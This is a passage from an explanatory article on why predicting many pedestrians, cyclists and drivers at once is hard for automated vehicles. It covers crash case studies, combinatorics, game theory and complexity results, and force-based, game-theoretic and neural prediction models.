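Retraining on recent data helps, but the company also keeps changing the vehicle. Bindley reports that Waymo regularly updates its software. The pedestrian surprised by the accelerating car concluded at once, and correctly, that its programming had become more aggressive, and he may well wait longer next time.

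Pedestrians in the same city also learn at different speeds. Scientific American gives the example of Rome, where residents cross calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate. A model trained in a district where robotaxis have run for years could therefore mispredict pedestrians in one where they arrived last month, even if the streets look the same. Developers could detect changes in pedestrian behavior by tracking, for each district and software version, how often people step out when a vehicle is at a given speed and distance. They would also have to keep some of the newest encounters out of the training data to check whether the model still predicts them.

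## Why does prediction get harder with every added road user?

A pedestrian at a busy junction may be reacting to a cyclist, an oncoming bus or the person beside them at the kerb, as well as to an automated vehicle. To predict what the pedestrian will do, the vehicle's software has to account for road users who may never come near it.

### A collision between two others

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto the crossing against her signal, passed in front of the Cruise vehicle and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise vehicle's lane. The Cruise vehicle ran her over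 and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres.

In an analysis that Cruise (2024) published, the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the automated vehicle's path, not whether the two would conflict with each other.

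With eight other road users, a vehicle that checks only its own conflicts considers eight pairs. Another 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2) don't include the vehicle. A computer can compare 28 pairs of paths almost instantly, so computing power was not the obstacle in San Francisco.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise vehicle might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman (2024) disagrees in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, citing Exponent's own calculation that the vehicle could have avoided her completely by starting to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed. Exponent's conclusion fits human drivers, who by its estimate need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but software can react much faster.

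Slowing down early would also have required only gentle braking. When the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise vehicle was travelling at 7.9 metres per second, roughly 23 metres from where it later struck her. Braking at about 1.3 metres per second squared from then on would have been enough to avoid hitting her. Nobody could have predicted exactly where she would land, but the vehicle could have slowed down without that prediction.

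According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact. But CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a similar chain of collisions in Dallas in August 2026.

### Too many combinations

Suppose eight road users can each go, wait or turn. There are then 3⁸ = 6,561 possible outcomes, and a ninth road user raises this to 19,683. If each of the original eight makes two such decisions in a row, there are about 43 million outcomes.

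A computer a thousand times faster could list the outcomes for only about six more road users in the same time. Recorded examples of each outcome also become scarcer as road users are added. A million recorded scenes with eight road users would contain an average of 152 examples of each outcome, while a million scenes with twelve would contain fewer than two.

Fortunately, most of these outcomes are very unlikely or make no difference to the vehicle, so practical methods don't list them all.

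### Forecasts that have to fit together

Suppose the software forecasts the next manoeuvre of each of eight road users correctly 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). If better data raised the accuracy of each forecast to 99 per cent, the chance of getting all eight right would rise to 92 per cent.

Forecasting errors in traffic often aren't independent. If the software misses an ambulance that everyone else is reacting to, many of its forecasts will fail at once. If each of eight forecasts has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 per cent, if all eight always fail together.

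Forecasts can also be right for each road user separately but wrong for the scene as a whole. Suppose that when a pedestrian and a cyclist approach the same spot, the pedestrian goes first in 40 per cent of encounters, the cyclist goes first in 40 per cent, and both stop in 20 per cent. Each of them waits in 60 per cent of encounters, so the best *marginal prediction*, a forecast for one road user alone, is that they will wait. Together, the two forecasts imply that both will stop, which happens in only 20 per cent of encounters.

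Multiplying the separate probabilities doesn't help either, because it gives a 16 per cent chance that both go at once, which never happens in this example. More data would make the separate forecasts more precise but wouldn't fix this. The software needs a *joint prediction* that covers both road users, which brings back the problem of too many combinations.

### Pedestrians who follow each other

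People waiting together at a kerb influence each other's decisions to cross. If eight people each independently had a 50 per cent chance of crossing in any given gap in traffic, all eight would cross in one gap out of 256. If seven of them always do what the eighth does, all eight cross in half of the gaps and nobody crosses in the other half. Software that treats them as independent would predict that about four people will cross, which never happens in this group.

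According to *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring* (2024), earlier research found that people standing next to the first person to cross tend to follow before the rest of the group. The survey *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) reports that groups pay less attention to traffic and often accept shorter gaps. The 2024 paper notes that studies agree that pedestrians influence one another but disagree about whether company generally makes them take more risks or fewer.

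Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, tested this with an automated vehicle. In virtual reality, 15 people in Spain and 15 in Australia stood at a crossing with a group of simulated pedestrians. A cautious group waited until the vehicle had stopped, while a daring one stepped out when it was 25 metres away and hadn't yet begun to brake. In each trial, the vehicle either braked gently to a stop, approached faster and braked hard to a stop, or approached at that higher speed but braked too gently to stop before the crossing.

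The Spanish participants entered the road earlier with the daring group than with the cautious one, even when the vehicle didn't yield. The Australians did so only when the vehicle braked gently to a stop. Participants followed daring groups even though these groups made them feel less confident and less safe.

The result for vehicles that didn't yield is the most worrying but the least certain. Every participant met the daring group with a non-yielding vehicle in one of the last two trials, so practice may explain part of the difference. The researchers also made dozens of comparisons with a test that finds a difference by chance up to one time in ten.

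With enough recordings from a city, software could learn how strongly people there follow each other when crossing. That would make a group easier to predict, but if the software were wrong about the first person to cross, it would also be wrong about the rest.

### Circular waiting

Suppose a pedestrian, a cyclist and a car all need the same patch of road. Each of the three pairs has to settle which of the two yields, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. Six of these produce an order in which the three can pass. In the other two, nobody can go. For example, the pedestrian waits for the car, the car for the cyclist, and the cyclist for the pedestrian.

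| Road users | Pairs | Ways to settle who yields | Orders | Share that are orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

All the other ways contain at least one circle, but with four or more road users, someone outside the circle may still be able to go.

These shares would be the chances of avoiding a circle if each pair tossed a coin to decide who yields, but people are more consistent than that. If everybody yields to whoever arrived earlier, no circle can form, because arrival times put all of them in a single order. A rule that compares only two road users at a time can still create a circle. Where drivers must yield to traffic from the right, four cars that reach a crossroads together each have to wait for the car on their right.

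Three or more road users can get stuck in a circle, each yielding to the next. Experiments that divide traffic into pairs can't reveal this problem. A computer can quickly find such a circle in a set of pairwise forecasts, but the forecasts don't show who will lose patience and move first.

### Nothing to select the order

Even without circles, the software has to predict which order the road users will settle on. Three road users can go in six different orders. If going out of turn means a collision, each order is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing only their own move. With six road users, there are 720 such equilibria. A faster computer could list them sooner, but the list doesn't show which one people will choose.

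The problem remains even when everybody wants the same thing. Two people who meet on a narrow pavement both want to get past and don't mind which side they take, but they may still step the same way and block each other. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that treating such a group as one decision-maker gives the right value for the best plan, but doesn't show which of several equally good plans each person will follow.

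Experience can settle the choice, but not always on the best outcome. Suppose two drivers lose no time if both merge promptly, and 2 seconds each if both are cautious. If only one is prompt, that driver has to brake hard, which counts as a loss of 10 seconds, while the cautious one still loses 2. Being prompt is worthwhile only if the other driver is prompt more than 80 per cent of the time. Garrido-Merchán notes that players who learn independently and sometimes make mistakes tend to end up with the safer equilibrium, which here is mutual caution, even if another would be better for everyone.

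Recordings can therefore help by showing what local people usually do. They help less at a new junction or where local people have no settled habit.

### Hidden goals and beliefs about beliefs

*Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* points out that software rarely has information about a pedestrian's destination. If each of eight people could be heading for either of two places, there are 256 combinations of goals. Watching people for longer narrows these down, but the vehicle often has to act within seconds.

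People's actions also depend on what they expect of each other. A pedestrian who wonders whether a driver will yield may consider what the driver expects the pedestrian to do, what the driver thinks the pedestrian expects, and so on. With two people, each has one belief to consider at every level of this reasoning, but with six, each has 5 at the first level, 25 at the second and 125 at the third, because everyone has beliefs about five others.

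In a Nash equilibrium, everybody's expectations about the others are correct, which ends this regress. Real people seem to stop reasoning after a step or two. In a game that the economist Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random picks 33, someone who expects them to pick 33 picks 22, and endless reasoning leads to 0. Most first guesses were consistent with no more than two steps of this reasoning.

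Nagel's players had time to think and didn't risk injury, so the result may not carry over exactly to a road. If pedestrians stop reasoning equally early, software needs to consider only a few levels of reasoning, as the planner by Dang and colleagues does. But it still has to estimate each person's level, and three possible levels for each of eight people again give 6,561 combinations.

Road users also see different parts of the same scene. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 an empty Waymo stopped at a junction with no marked crossing. Waymo says that the vehicle was yielding to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, as state law requires, and that the pedestrian then crossed safely. A human driver hit a car that had stopped behind the Waymo and pushed that car into the Waymo.

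Both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one said they hadn't seen anyone crossing. Police cited the driver who caused the first impact for following too closely. In Denver7's *What to do if you're in a crash with a Waymo*, Waymo says its vehicle was at a complete stop, but neither report establishes how abruptly it had stopped.

The accounts are compatible, because drivers behind a stopped vehicle may not notice the person it has stopped for. To predict this crash, the Waymo's software would have had to estimate what two drivers behind it could see and whether the second was leaving enough room to stop behind the first.

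One crash doesn't show that yielding vehicles are especially likely to be hit from behind. *Rise of the machines*, a study published by IIHS, found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended cars with human drivers. But this figure includes only crashes that directly involved a Waymo. If the middle car in Denver had stopped a little further back, the first impact might not have pushed it into the Waymo, and the crash wouldn't have been counted.

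### When a fraction of a second decides

Suppose the software predicts that a cyclist will reach a crossing point in 3.0 seconds and a pedestrian in 3.1, and whoever arrives first goes first. If each estimate has a typical error of 0.2 seconds, the cyclist has only a 64 per cent chance of going first. Halving the errors raises this to 76 per cent. If the predicted gap were a full second, the chance would be almost 100 per cent even with the larger errors.

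A small prediction error usually doesn't matter, but when two road users are nearly tied for who goes first, it can reverse their order and change what happens next. If a pedestrian goes before a cyclist, for example, the cyclist may have to stop and set off again. A vehicle behind the cyclist then waits longer, and meanwhile more people reach the kerb and want to cross. If the software has to predict three such near ties in a row, it gets all of them right 26 per cent of the time, or 44 per cent with the errors halved.

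Better sensors and more data can reduce these errors only up to a point, because people vary in how fast they walk and when they set off. The software can still detect when two road users are likely to arrive at about the same time. If one of them is its own vehicle, it can slow down early so that the other clearly arrives first.

### What complexity theory implies for traffic

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the time needed to solve it grows with its size, n. They generally consider polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, manageable and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, unmanageable. Two of their results seem to suggest that predicting traffic is hopeless.

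Finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, even with only two players. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes PPAD as, roughly, the class of search problems that must have a solution for the same mathematical reason that every game has an equilibrium. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in this class, so a fast method for finding equilibria would make it possible to solve all the others quickly too. Most experts doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

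*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that researchers first proved the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria for games with four or more players, then for three, and finally for two. In two-player games, the difficulty comes from giving each player more actions, so it doesn't depend on adding road users. A game in which two road users can each go or yield has only four outcomes and is easy to solve by hand.

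In the example with eight road users and three manoeuvres, a computer can easily find every equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. For each of the 6,561 outcomes, it checks whether any road user would gain by switching to one of their two other manoeuvres. This takes about 105,000 comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The work grows quickly once the road users make several decisions in a row.

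Finding an approximate equilibrium, in which each player could gain only a little by changing strategy, is somewhat easier than finding an exact one. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the problem is still PPAD-complete if the permitted gain must shrink as the number of actions grows. If the permitted gain is fixed, a known method solves the problem in time that grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

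The result may matter more as a reason to doubt that people play equilibria in complicated scenes. If a computer can't find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, drivers and pedestrians probably haven't worked one out either, although habits and traffic rules may have led them to one.

The second result is about a team whose members share one goal but each see only part of the situation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that finding the best plan for such a team over a limited period is *NEXP-complete*, even with two members. Unlike the result about equilibria, this proves that no polynomial-time method exists.

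The number of possible plans grows quickly with each added decision or team member. Suppose each member makes five decisions between two actions, and receives one of two possible observations after each decision. A plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 sequences. Each member has 2³¹ possible plans, or about 2 billion, and two members have about 4.6 billion billion combinations. A single decision-maker can avoid much of this search by summarizing past observations in a belief, but that isn't enough in a team, because the best action also depends on what the other members have seen.

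Road users have different goals, and planning for them is in general no easier than planning for users who share one goal, because the general problem includes shared goals as a special case. More importantly, an automated vehicle needs only its own plan and a model of how the others will behave, which is a problem for a single decision-maker. The result applies more directly to a fleet whose vehicles have to coordinate while each sees a different part of the road.

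Both results also describe the worst case, meaning that some problems of each kind are extremely hard, but many of those that arise on roads may not be. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify types of team problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Among other conditions, one member's actions must not affect how the others move or what they observe. That is roughly true of vehicles several streets apart, but not of a pedestrian and a vehicle at the same crossing. In the classes of problem Goldman and Zilberstein studied, letting the members communicate did not make the worst case easier.

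Shared information can help in other cases. Garrido-Merchán describes a result that when team members share part of what they have observed, planning for them is equivalent to planning for one imaginary coordinator who knows the shared part. Road users near a junction can see most of each other's positions and movements, so much of their information is shared. But a driver's view may be blocked, and nobody can directly see where another person wants to go or whether they have noticed the vehicle.

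## How are many road users modelled at once?

No computer can work through every way in which nine road users might behave over several seconds, so each practical method leaves something out. Some models use a formula to calculate how people react, rather than having them make choices. Others model those choices but solve a smaller or simpler game. Researchers also train neural networks on recordings of whole scenes, or let many simulated road users learn from each other without recordings.

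### Pedestrians as particles

The formula approach comes from physics. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), treat pedestrians as if forces were pushing them around. The forces aren't physical. They stand for a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, and the model simply adds them:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + Σ repulsion from each person + Σ repulsion from each wall

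The first term drives people towards their destination. The parameter τ sets how quickly they return to their desired velocity, and is half a second in the simulations. The full model also includes random variation and attractions, such as friends and shop windows.

Repulsion fades quickly with distance. With the published values, a person standing r metres away slows or deflects a pedestrian by 7 × e^(−r/0.3) metres per second squared, which is about 1.3 at half a metre and 0.25 at one metre. Anyone outside the pedestrian's field of view has half the usual effect.

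This removes the problem of too many combinations. Nine road users produce 72 repulsions at each moment (9 × 8), and a hundred produce 9,900, which a computer can easily calculate.

The best evidence for the model is that it reproduces two patterns seen in real crowds without being programmed to. When two simulated crowds walked in opposite directions along a walkway 10 metres wide, they sorted themselves into about four lanes. At a narrow door, one group streamed through for a while, then the other. Helbing and Molnár stress that these patterns don't come from strategic thinking, because the simulated pedestrians only react.

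But a pedestrian and a driver at an unmarked crossing may well think strategically. Suppose they are about to reach the same point at the same time. In a force model, repulsion slows them both, but the equation gives neither a way to conclude that the other has given way. If the driver brakes early, the push on the pedestrian weakens, but the simulated driver can't brake *in order to* let the pedestrian go first. Helbing and Molnár themselves recommend force models for familiar situations with automatic reactions, and decision models for complex or new ones.

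*Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) points out that force models don't explicitly represent how a vehicle can move (a car can't move sideways, for example). They also have many parameters to calibrate and are hard to scale up to dense traffic.

One remedy is to use a force model for simple encounters and a game for the rest. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (Johora and Müller, 2021) does this for streets where pedestrians and cars mix without formal priority. If a pedestrian is already walking in front of a car, the car brakes. If it is still unclear who will go first, the software uses a leader-follower game in which each party can continue or slow down, and the pedestrian can also walk around behind the car. The force model then turns the chosen actions into movement. In simulations of 117 conflicts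 recorded in Hamburg, the behaviour generally matched the recordings, although in one scene the paper describes in detail, the simulated driver braked and accelerated more sharply than the real one.

*On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users* (Johora, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares a later version with a classic force model in three places. It measures error as the average distance between simulated and real pedestrians.

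| Place | Pedestrians | Cars | Classic force model | Forces and games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street in Hamburg | 206 | 126 | 1.12 m | 0.75 m |
| Campus in Dalian, China | 607 | 39 | 1.50 m | 0.64 m |
| University car park in Ohio | 208 | 26 | 1.19 m | 0.55 m |

The improvement is large, but it's unclear how much of it comes from the games. The newer model also adds forces for encounters with cars and separate settings for different groups of pedestrians, and the researchers didn't test it without the games. They also took each person's destination from the end of their recorded path, which a vehicle on the road wouldn't know.

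The settings didn't transfer between sites either. With one set of values for all pedestrians at each site, the fitted strength of a car's repulsion was nearly eight times as high in Hamburg as in Ohio. On the crowded Dalian campus, simulated pedestrians overlapped with cars about as much as in the classic model.

### Splitting the scene into smaller games

Most people in a busy street have no conflict with most of the others. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* notes that many encounters can be modelled without game theory because people are heading for different places, but that competition for a narrow passage requires it.

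A model could include interactions only between road users whose paths conflict. Suppose that, of nine road users, three meet at a crossing, four meet in two separate pairs, and two are in nobody's way. If each has three possible manoeuvres, the whole scene has 19,683 outcomes, but treating the groups separately leaves 27 + 9 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 51.

How much computation this saves depends on whether the groups are actually separate. Johora and Müller model each conflict as one game between a leader and one or more followers, and all the followers choose the same action. They ignore conflicts between followers because the software might otherwise have to treat every possible subset of conflicts as one game. The Cruise vehicle's software in San Francisco also ignored a conflict between two other road users.

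Another way to model a larger scene is to reuse a model of one vehicle and one pedestrian. Pavelko, Skugor and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theory-Based Modeling of Multi-Vehicle/Multi-Pedestrian Interaction at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, took a model they had already calibrated for single pairs and applied it to several vehicles and pedestrians without changing its structure or parameters. This avoids collecting new data for every size of group, but it assumes that people treat a crowd as a collection of individual encounters, which is not true of pedestrians who follow each other across the road.

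Work that models many road users at once is still fairly uncommon. Crosato, Tian and colleagues note in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* that researchers have paid less attention to scenes with several vehicles and several pedestrians.

A network can also learn whom to include. Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025), in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, give each other road user j a weight m between 0 and 1, and multiply the penalty for being close to them by it:

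interaction penalty = Σ m(j) × penalty for closeness to j

Training for planning rewards the network for keeping the vehicle's own penalty low and for including few other players. On the road, the software would include only players with a weight above 0.5.

In simulations with ten moving agents, the network selected games with fewer than three players on average. The planning agent's closest distance to any other agent averaged 0.50 metres, compared with 0.57 metres when it considered every agent. With a simple rule that included every agent within 1.5 metres, the average was 0.48 metres, so the network's advantage over this rule may be due to chance.

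Knowing each person's destination affected prediction accuracy far more than the method used to select players. On recordings of real pedestrians, the average errors of all the selection methods tested were within 6 millimetres of each other. In the ten-agent simulations, the prediction error roughly doubled, from about 0.25 to 0.48 metres, when the software had to infer people's destinations instead of being given them.

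### Solving the remaining game approximately

A leader-follower game can include more than two road users if the software sorts them by right of way and lets each choose in turn. *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (2022) states that the computation grows exponentially with the number of road users in this approach.

Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, avoid listing the choices. They use the fact that one special kind of game is easy to solve exactly. In a *linear-quadratic game*, movement follows linear equations, and each player's costs are quadratic, so they rise with the square of a deviation. Traffic isn't like this, but over a small enough range it nearly is. The method works as follows:

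1. Guess a strategy for every player and simulate the resulting movements.
2. Approximate the movements and costs near that simulation with linear and quadratic ones.
3. Solve this simpler game exactly.
4. Move everyone's strategy a small way towards the solution.
5. Simulate again, and repeat until the movements stop changing.

The small steps are necessary because the approximation fails far from the simulated movements. The result for each player is a rule for reacting:

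control = planned control − P × (actual state − expected state)

The state includes every road user's position and speed, so P specifies how the vehicle should respond if, for example, the pedestrian is half a metre ahead of their position in the plan. If the relevant number in P were 0.4, the vehicle would brake harder by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 metres per second squared.

The first solution for two cars and a pedestrian at a junction took less than a quarter of a second on a laptop. Qiu and colleagues show that solving time for this kind of game grows with the cube of the number of players. Solving for nine players would therefore take about 27 times as long as for three, whereas the number of combinations would grow 729-fold if each player had three possible manoeuvres.

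Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' method finds only local solutions. They can't guarantee that it will converge, because a step that improves the vehicle's objective may worsen the pedestrian's, whereas ordinary optimisation has a single objective for judging each step. When the method does converge, the strategies are an equilibrium of the approximate game but not necessarily of the original. As with other solvers for continuous games, the outcome also depends on the initial guess.

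*Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to save computing time. At each step, every road user chooses among a few headings, and the planner looks for a combination in which nobody would gain by changing only their own heading. In a simulated junction with two vehicles and a pedestrian, it took about 1 second to do all the computing for a five-second encounter, compared with 178 seconds for the iterative linear-quadratic planner and 46 seconds for another optimising planner.

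The 178 seconds covers a whole encounter and the quarter of a second above covers one solution, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The two groups may also have used different code and computers. When researchers run a competitor's method themselves, the result is weak evidence of how fast that method can be.

The fast planner assumes that everyone except the automated vehicle keeps a constant speed. Pedestrians can steer around a car but can't slow down to let it pass, so the game leaves out most of what people negotiate at a crossing. The vehicle does adjust its speed, but by a separate rule that considers only the nearest road user. Adding two more pedestrians tripled the computing time to 3 seconds. If every further pair also tripled it, a five-second encounter with seven road users would take 9 seconds to compute.

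The researchers also ran the planner on a shuttle bus that travels at up to 20 kilometres an hour. In a test with only two players, the bus avoided a car pulling out near a bus stop.

Published game-theoretic models rarely include many more than four road users. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024) models four recorded by a drone in Aachen: two pedestrians on a crossing, a car waiting to turn across it, and a car behind waiting to go straight on. A pairwise model could easily miss that the second driver, who has no conflict with the pedestrians, still can't move until they have crossed.

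### Many players, one optimisation

In some games, a single number can stand in for everybody's separate interests. Economists call these *potential games*. Write J for one player's cost and Φ for the shared number, or potential. Whenever that player alone changes their action,

change in J = change in Φ

If no player can lower Φ by changing only their own action, no player can lower their own cost either, so the players are in a Nash equilibrium. A computer can therefore minimise Φ instead of solving a separate problem for each player.

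Chicken, with 4 seconds lost by yielding and 100 by crashing, is a potential game. To get Φ, add each player's loss from yielding and count a crash once:

| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 8 | 4 |
| Pedestrian goes | 4 | 100 |

If both are yielding and the pedestrian decides to go instead, the pedestrian saves 4 seconds and Φ falls from 8 to 4. The two cells with the lowest Φ are the two pure equilibria.

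This works because a crash is equally bad for both. If it counts as 1,000 seconds for the pedestrian and 100 for the vehicle, no single number can track both players' costs. One solution is to weight the players. Dividing all of the pedestrian's losses by ten doesn't change what the pedestrian prefers, but it makes the crash count as 100 for both again:

| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
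| Pedestrian yields | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrian goes | 4 | 100 |

Both pure equilibria remain, but their potentials now differ. A computer that minimises the potential will select the equilibrium in which the pedestrian waits. The more a pedestrian has to lose in a crash, the less weight this method gives to their waiting time. A technique chosen to speed up computation therefore also determines who goes first, which a designer could easily overlook.

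*Strategic Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Domains* (2023) models four agents with a weighted potential game. From 200 random starting positions, its method found a solution in 26 milliseconds on average. One established solver took 577 milliseconds, and another took 248 milliseconds in the runs where it reached a solution.

| Method | Players | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative linear-quadratic game (Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) | 2 cars, 1 pedestrian | Under 0.25 s for the first solution |
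| The same kind of solver in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* | 2 cars, 1 pedestrian | Well under 0.75 s per solution |
| Choice of headings (Panahandeh and colleagues) | 2 vehicles, 1 pedestrian | 1.0 s for a 5 s encounter |
| Choice of headings (Panahandeh and colleagues) | 2 vehicles, 3 pedestrians | 3 s for a 5 s encounter |
| Weighted potential game | 4 agents | 0.026 s per solution |

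Combining everyone's problems into one still leaves a large problem, and *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) notes that it grows as agents are added. In *Distributed Potential iLQR* (2023), solution quality became erratic above six agents when the solver had limited time. Dividing the agents into local games by proximity kept the results steadier, but this again assumes that distant agents don't matter.

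### Learning whole scenes from recordings

A trained network doesn't have to solve a game while the vehicle is driving. It learns from recordings what usually happens next. Most current designs share information among road users through *attention*. The network represents each road user's recent movement as a list of numbers, h, and updates each list with a weighted mixture of everyone's:

new h(i) = Σ a(i, j) × W × h(j)

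W is a table of numbers learned in training. The weight a(i, j) measures how much road user j matters to road user i. The network calculates a relevance score for every pair and converts each road user's scores into weights that add up to one. If a pedestrian's scores were 2 for a cyclist, 0 for a bus and −1 for a parked car, the weights would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A *graph network* works similarly but usually passes information only between road users that it treats as connected, such as those close together.

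Sharing information doesn't by itself make forecasts consistent. A network may have information about both a pedestrian and a cyclist and still forecast separately that each will wait. One solution is to forecast several futures for each and score the combinations. In *Motion Transformer*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2022) combined six futures for each of two road users into 36 pairs, multiplied the separate probabilities, and kept the six most probable pairs. This is quick, but it treats the two road users as independent. *M2I* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022) predicts which of the two will influence the other, then forecasts the second road user's response to each possible future of the first. Neither approach extends easily to a crowd, since eight road users with six futures each have about 1.7 million combinations.

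*Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021) can forecast a whole scene directly. During training, the network produces several futures, and the software compares them with the recording. For separate forecasts, it picks the closest future for each road user. For joint forecasts, it picks the one future that is closest for all road users together, so a good pedestrian forecast from one future can't be combined with a good cyclist forecast from another.

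Networks can also build a scene step by step, as the SMART network mentioned earlier does. In *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), each road user's next small movement depends on what all of them have done so far:

P(scene) = product over time of P(next movements | all earlier movements)

The software draws many samples instead of listing every combination. If the cyclist slows in one sample, the pedestrian can react by setting off. *MotionDiffuser* (Jiang, Cornman and colleagues, 2023) uses a *diffusion* model instead, which starts with random paths for everyone and repeatedly removes noise from all of them together until they form a plausible scene.

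Sampling can miss rare but dangerous outcomes. If such an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, a hundred samples have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

In Waymo's public benchmark for joint prediction, software receives one second of recorded movement and must predict the next eight seconds. *RetroMotion* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2025), which reported state-of-the-art results on the benchmark, first forecasts each road user separately, then revises the forecasts in pairs. The benchmark scores only two interacting road users at a time, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would predict the movements of nine road users at a junction.

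Prediction errors measured in metres also need careful interpretation for pedestrians. In eight seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 80 metres and a pedestrian about 11. A 2-metre error is small for the car, but it can mean predicting that a pedestrian will be on the pavement when they will be in the road.

### Do the networks use interaction?

A neural network that receives information about everybody may still mostly extend each person's own movement. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, 2020) showed that assuming people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction could predict their movement more accurately than the best neural networks of the time on standard recordings.

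Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, measured how much each kind of input contributed to prediction accuracy. On standard traffic and pedestrian recordings, the leading networks they tested used only the target's own past movement. On a dataset with richer social interaction, the same kinds of network also used some information about the other people. The recordings seem at least as responsible as the networks for the first result, since training does little to teach a network about interaction if that rarely improves its score.

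Average error is a poor measure of how well a network predicts interaction when few of the recorded people are interacting. Suppose that 95 per cent of them aren't reacting to anyone, and the network's average error for them is 0.3 metres. For the other 5 per cent, its error is 2 metres if it ignores interaction and 1 metre if it models it. Modelling interaction then halves the error in the encounters that matter most, but reduces the overall error only from 0.385 to 0.335 metres.

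Other networks' predictions depend on road users who don't influence the driver. For *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), people labelled which road users in Waymo's recordings could have influenced the driver. The researchers then deleted the others. This should not have affected the predictions, but the standard measure of error shifted by 25 to 38 per cent, depending on the network.

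These studies are several years old, and networks that generate scenes step by step may do better. A fair test would use only encounters in which it was unclear who would go first, and check whether the forecast for a pedestrian changes sensibly when the approaching car brakes or is removed from the scene.

### Learning from each other

Recordings contain few near-collisions and show only what people did in the situations that arose. *Self-play* avoids both limits by having simulated road users generate their own experience. Usually one network controls all of them, each seeing the scene from its own position, and training looks for the policy π that maximises

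average of Σ γ^t × reward at time t, when everybody uses π

γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. This is the multi-agent reinforcement learning described earlier for one driver and one pedestrian, on a much larger scale. All the expensive computation happens in training. Afterwards each road user needs only one quick calculation per decision, so nine need nine.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. The simulator, Gigaflow, produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors. The policy beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

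That is strong evidence that competent driving in traffic can emerge from little more than goals and penalties. The 17.5-year figure is less informative about real streets because it depends on how the other simulated road users behave.

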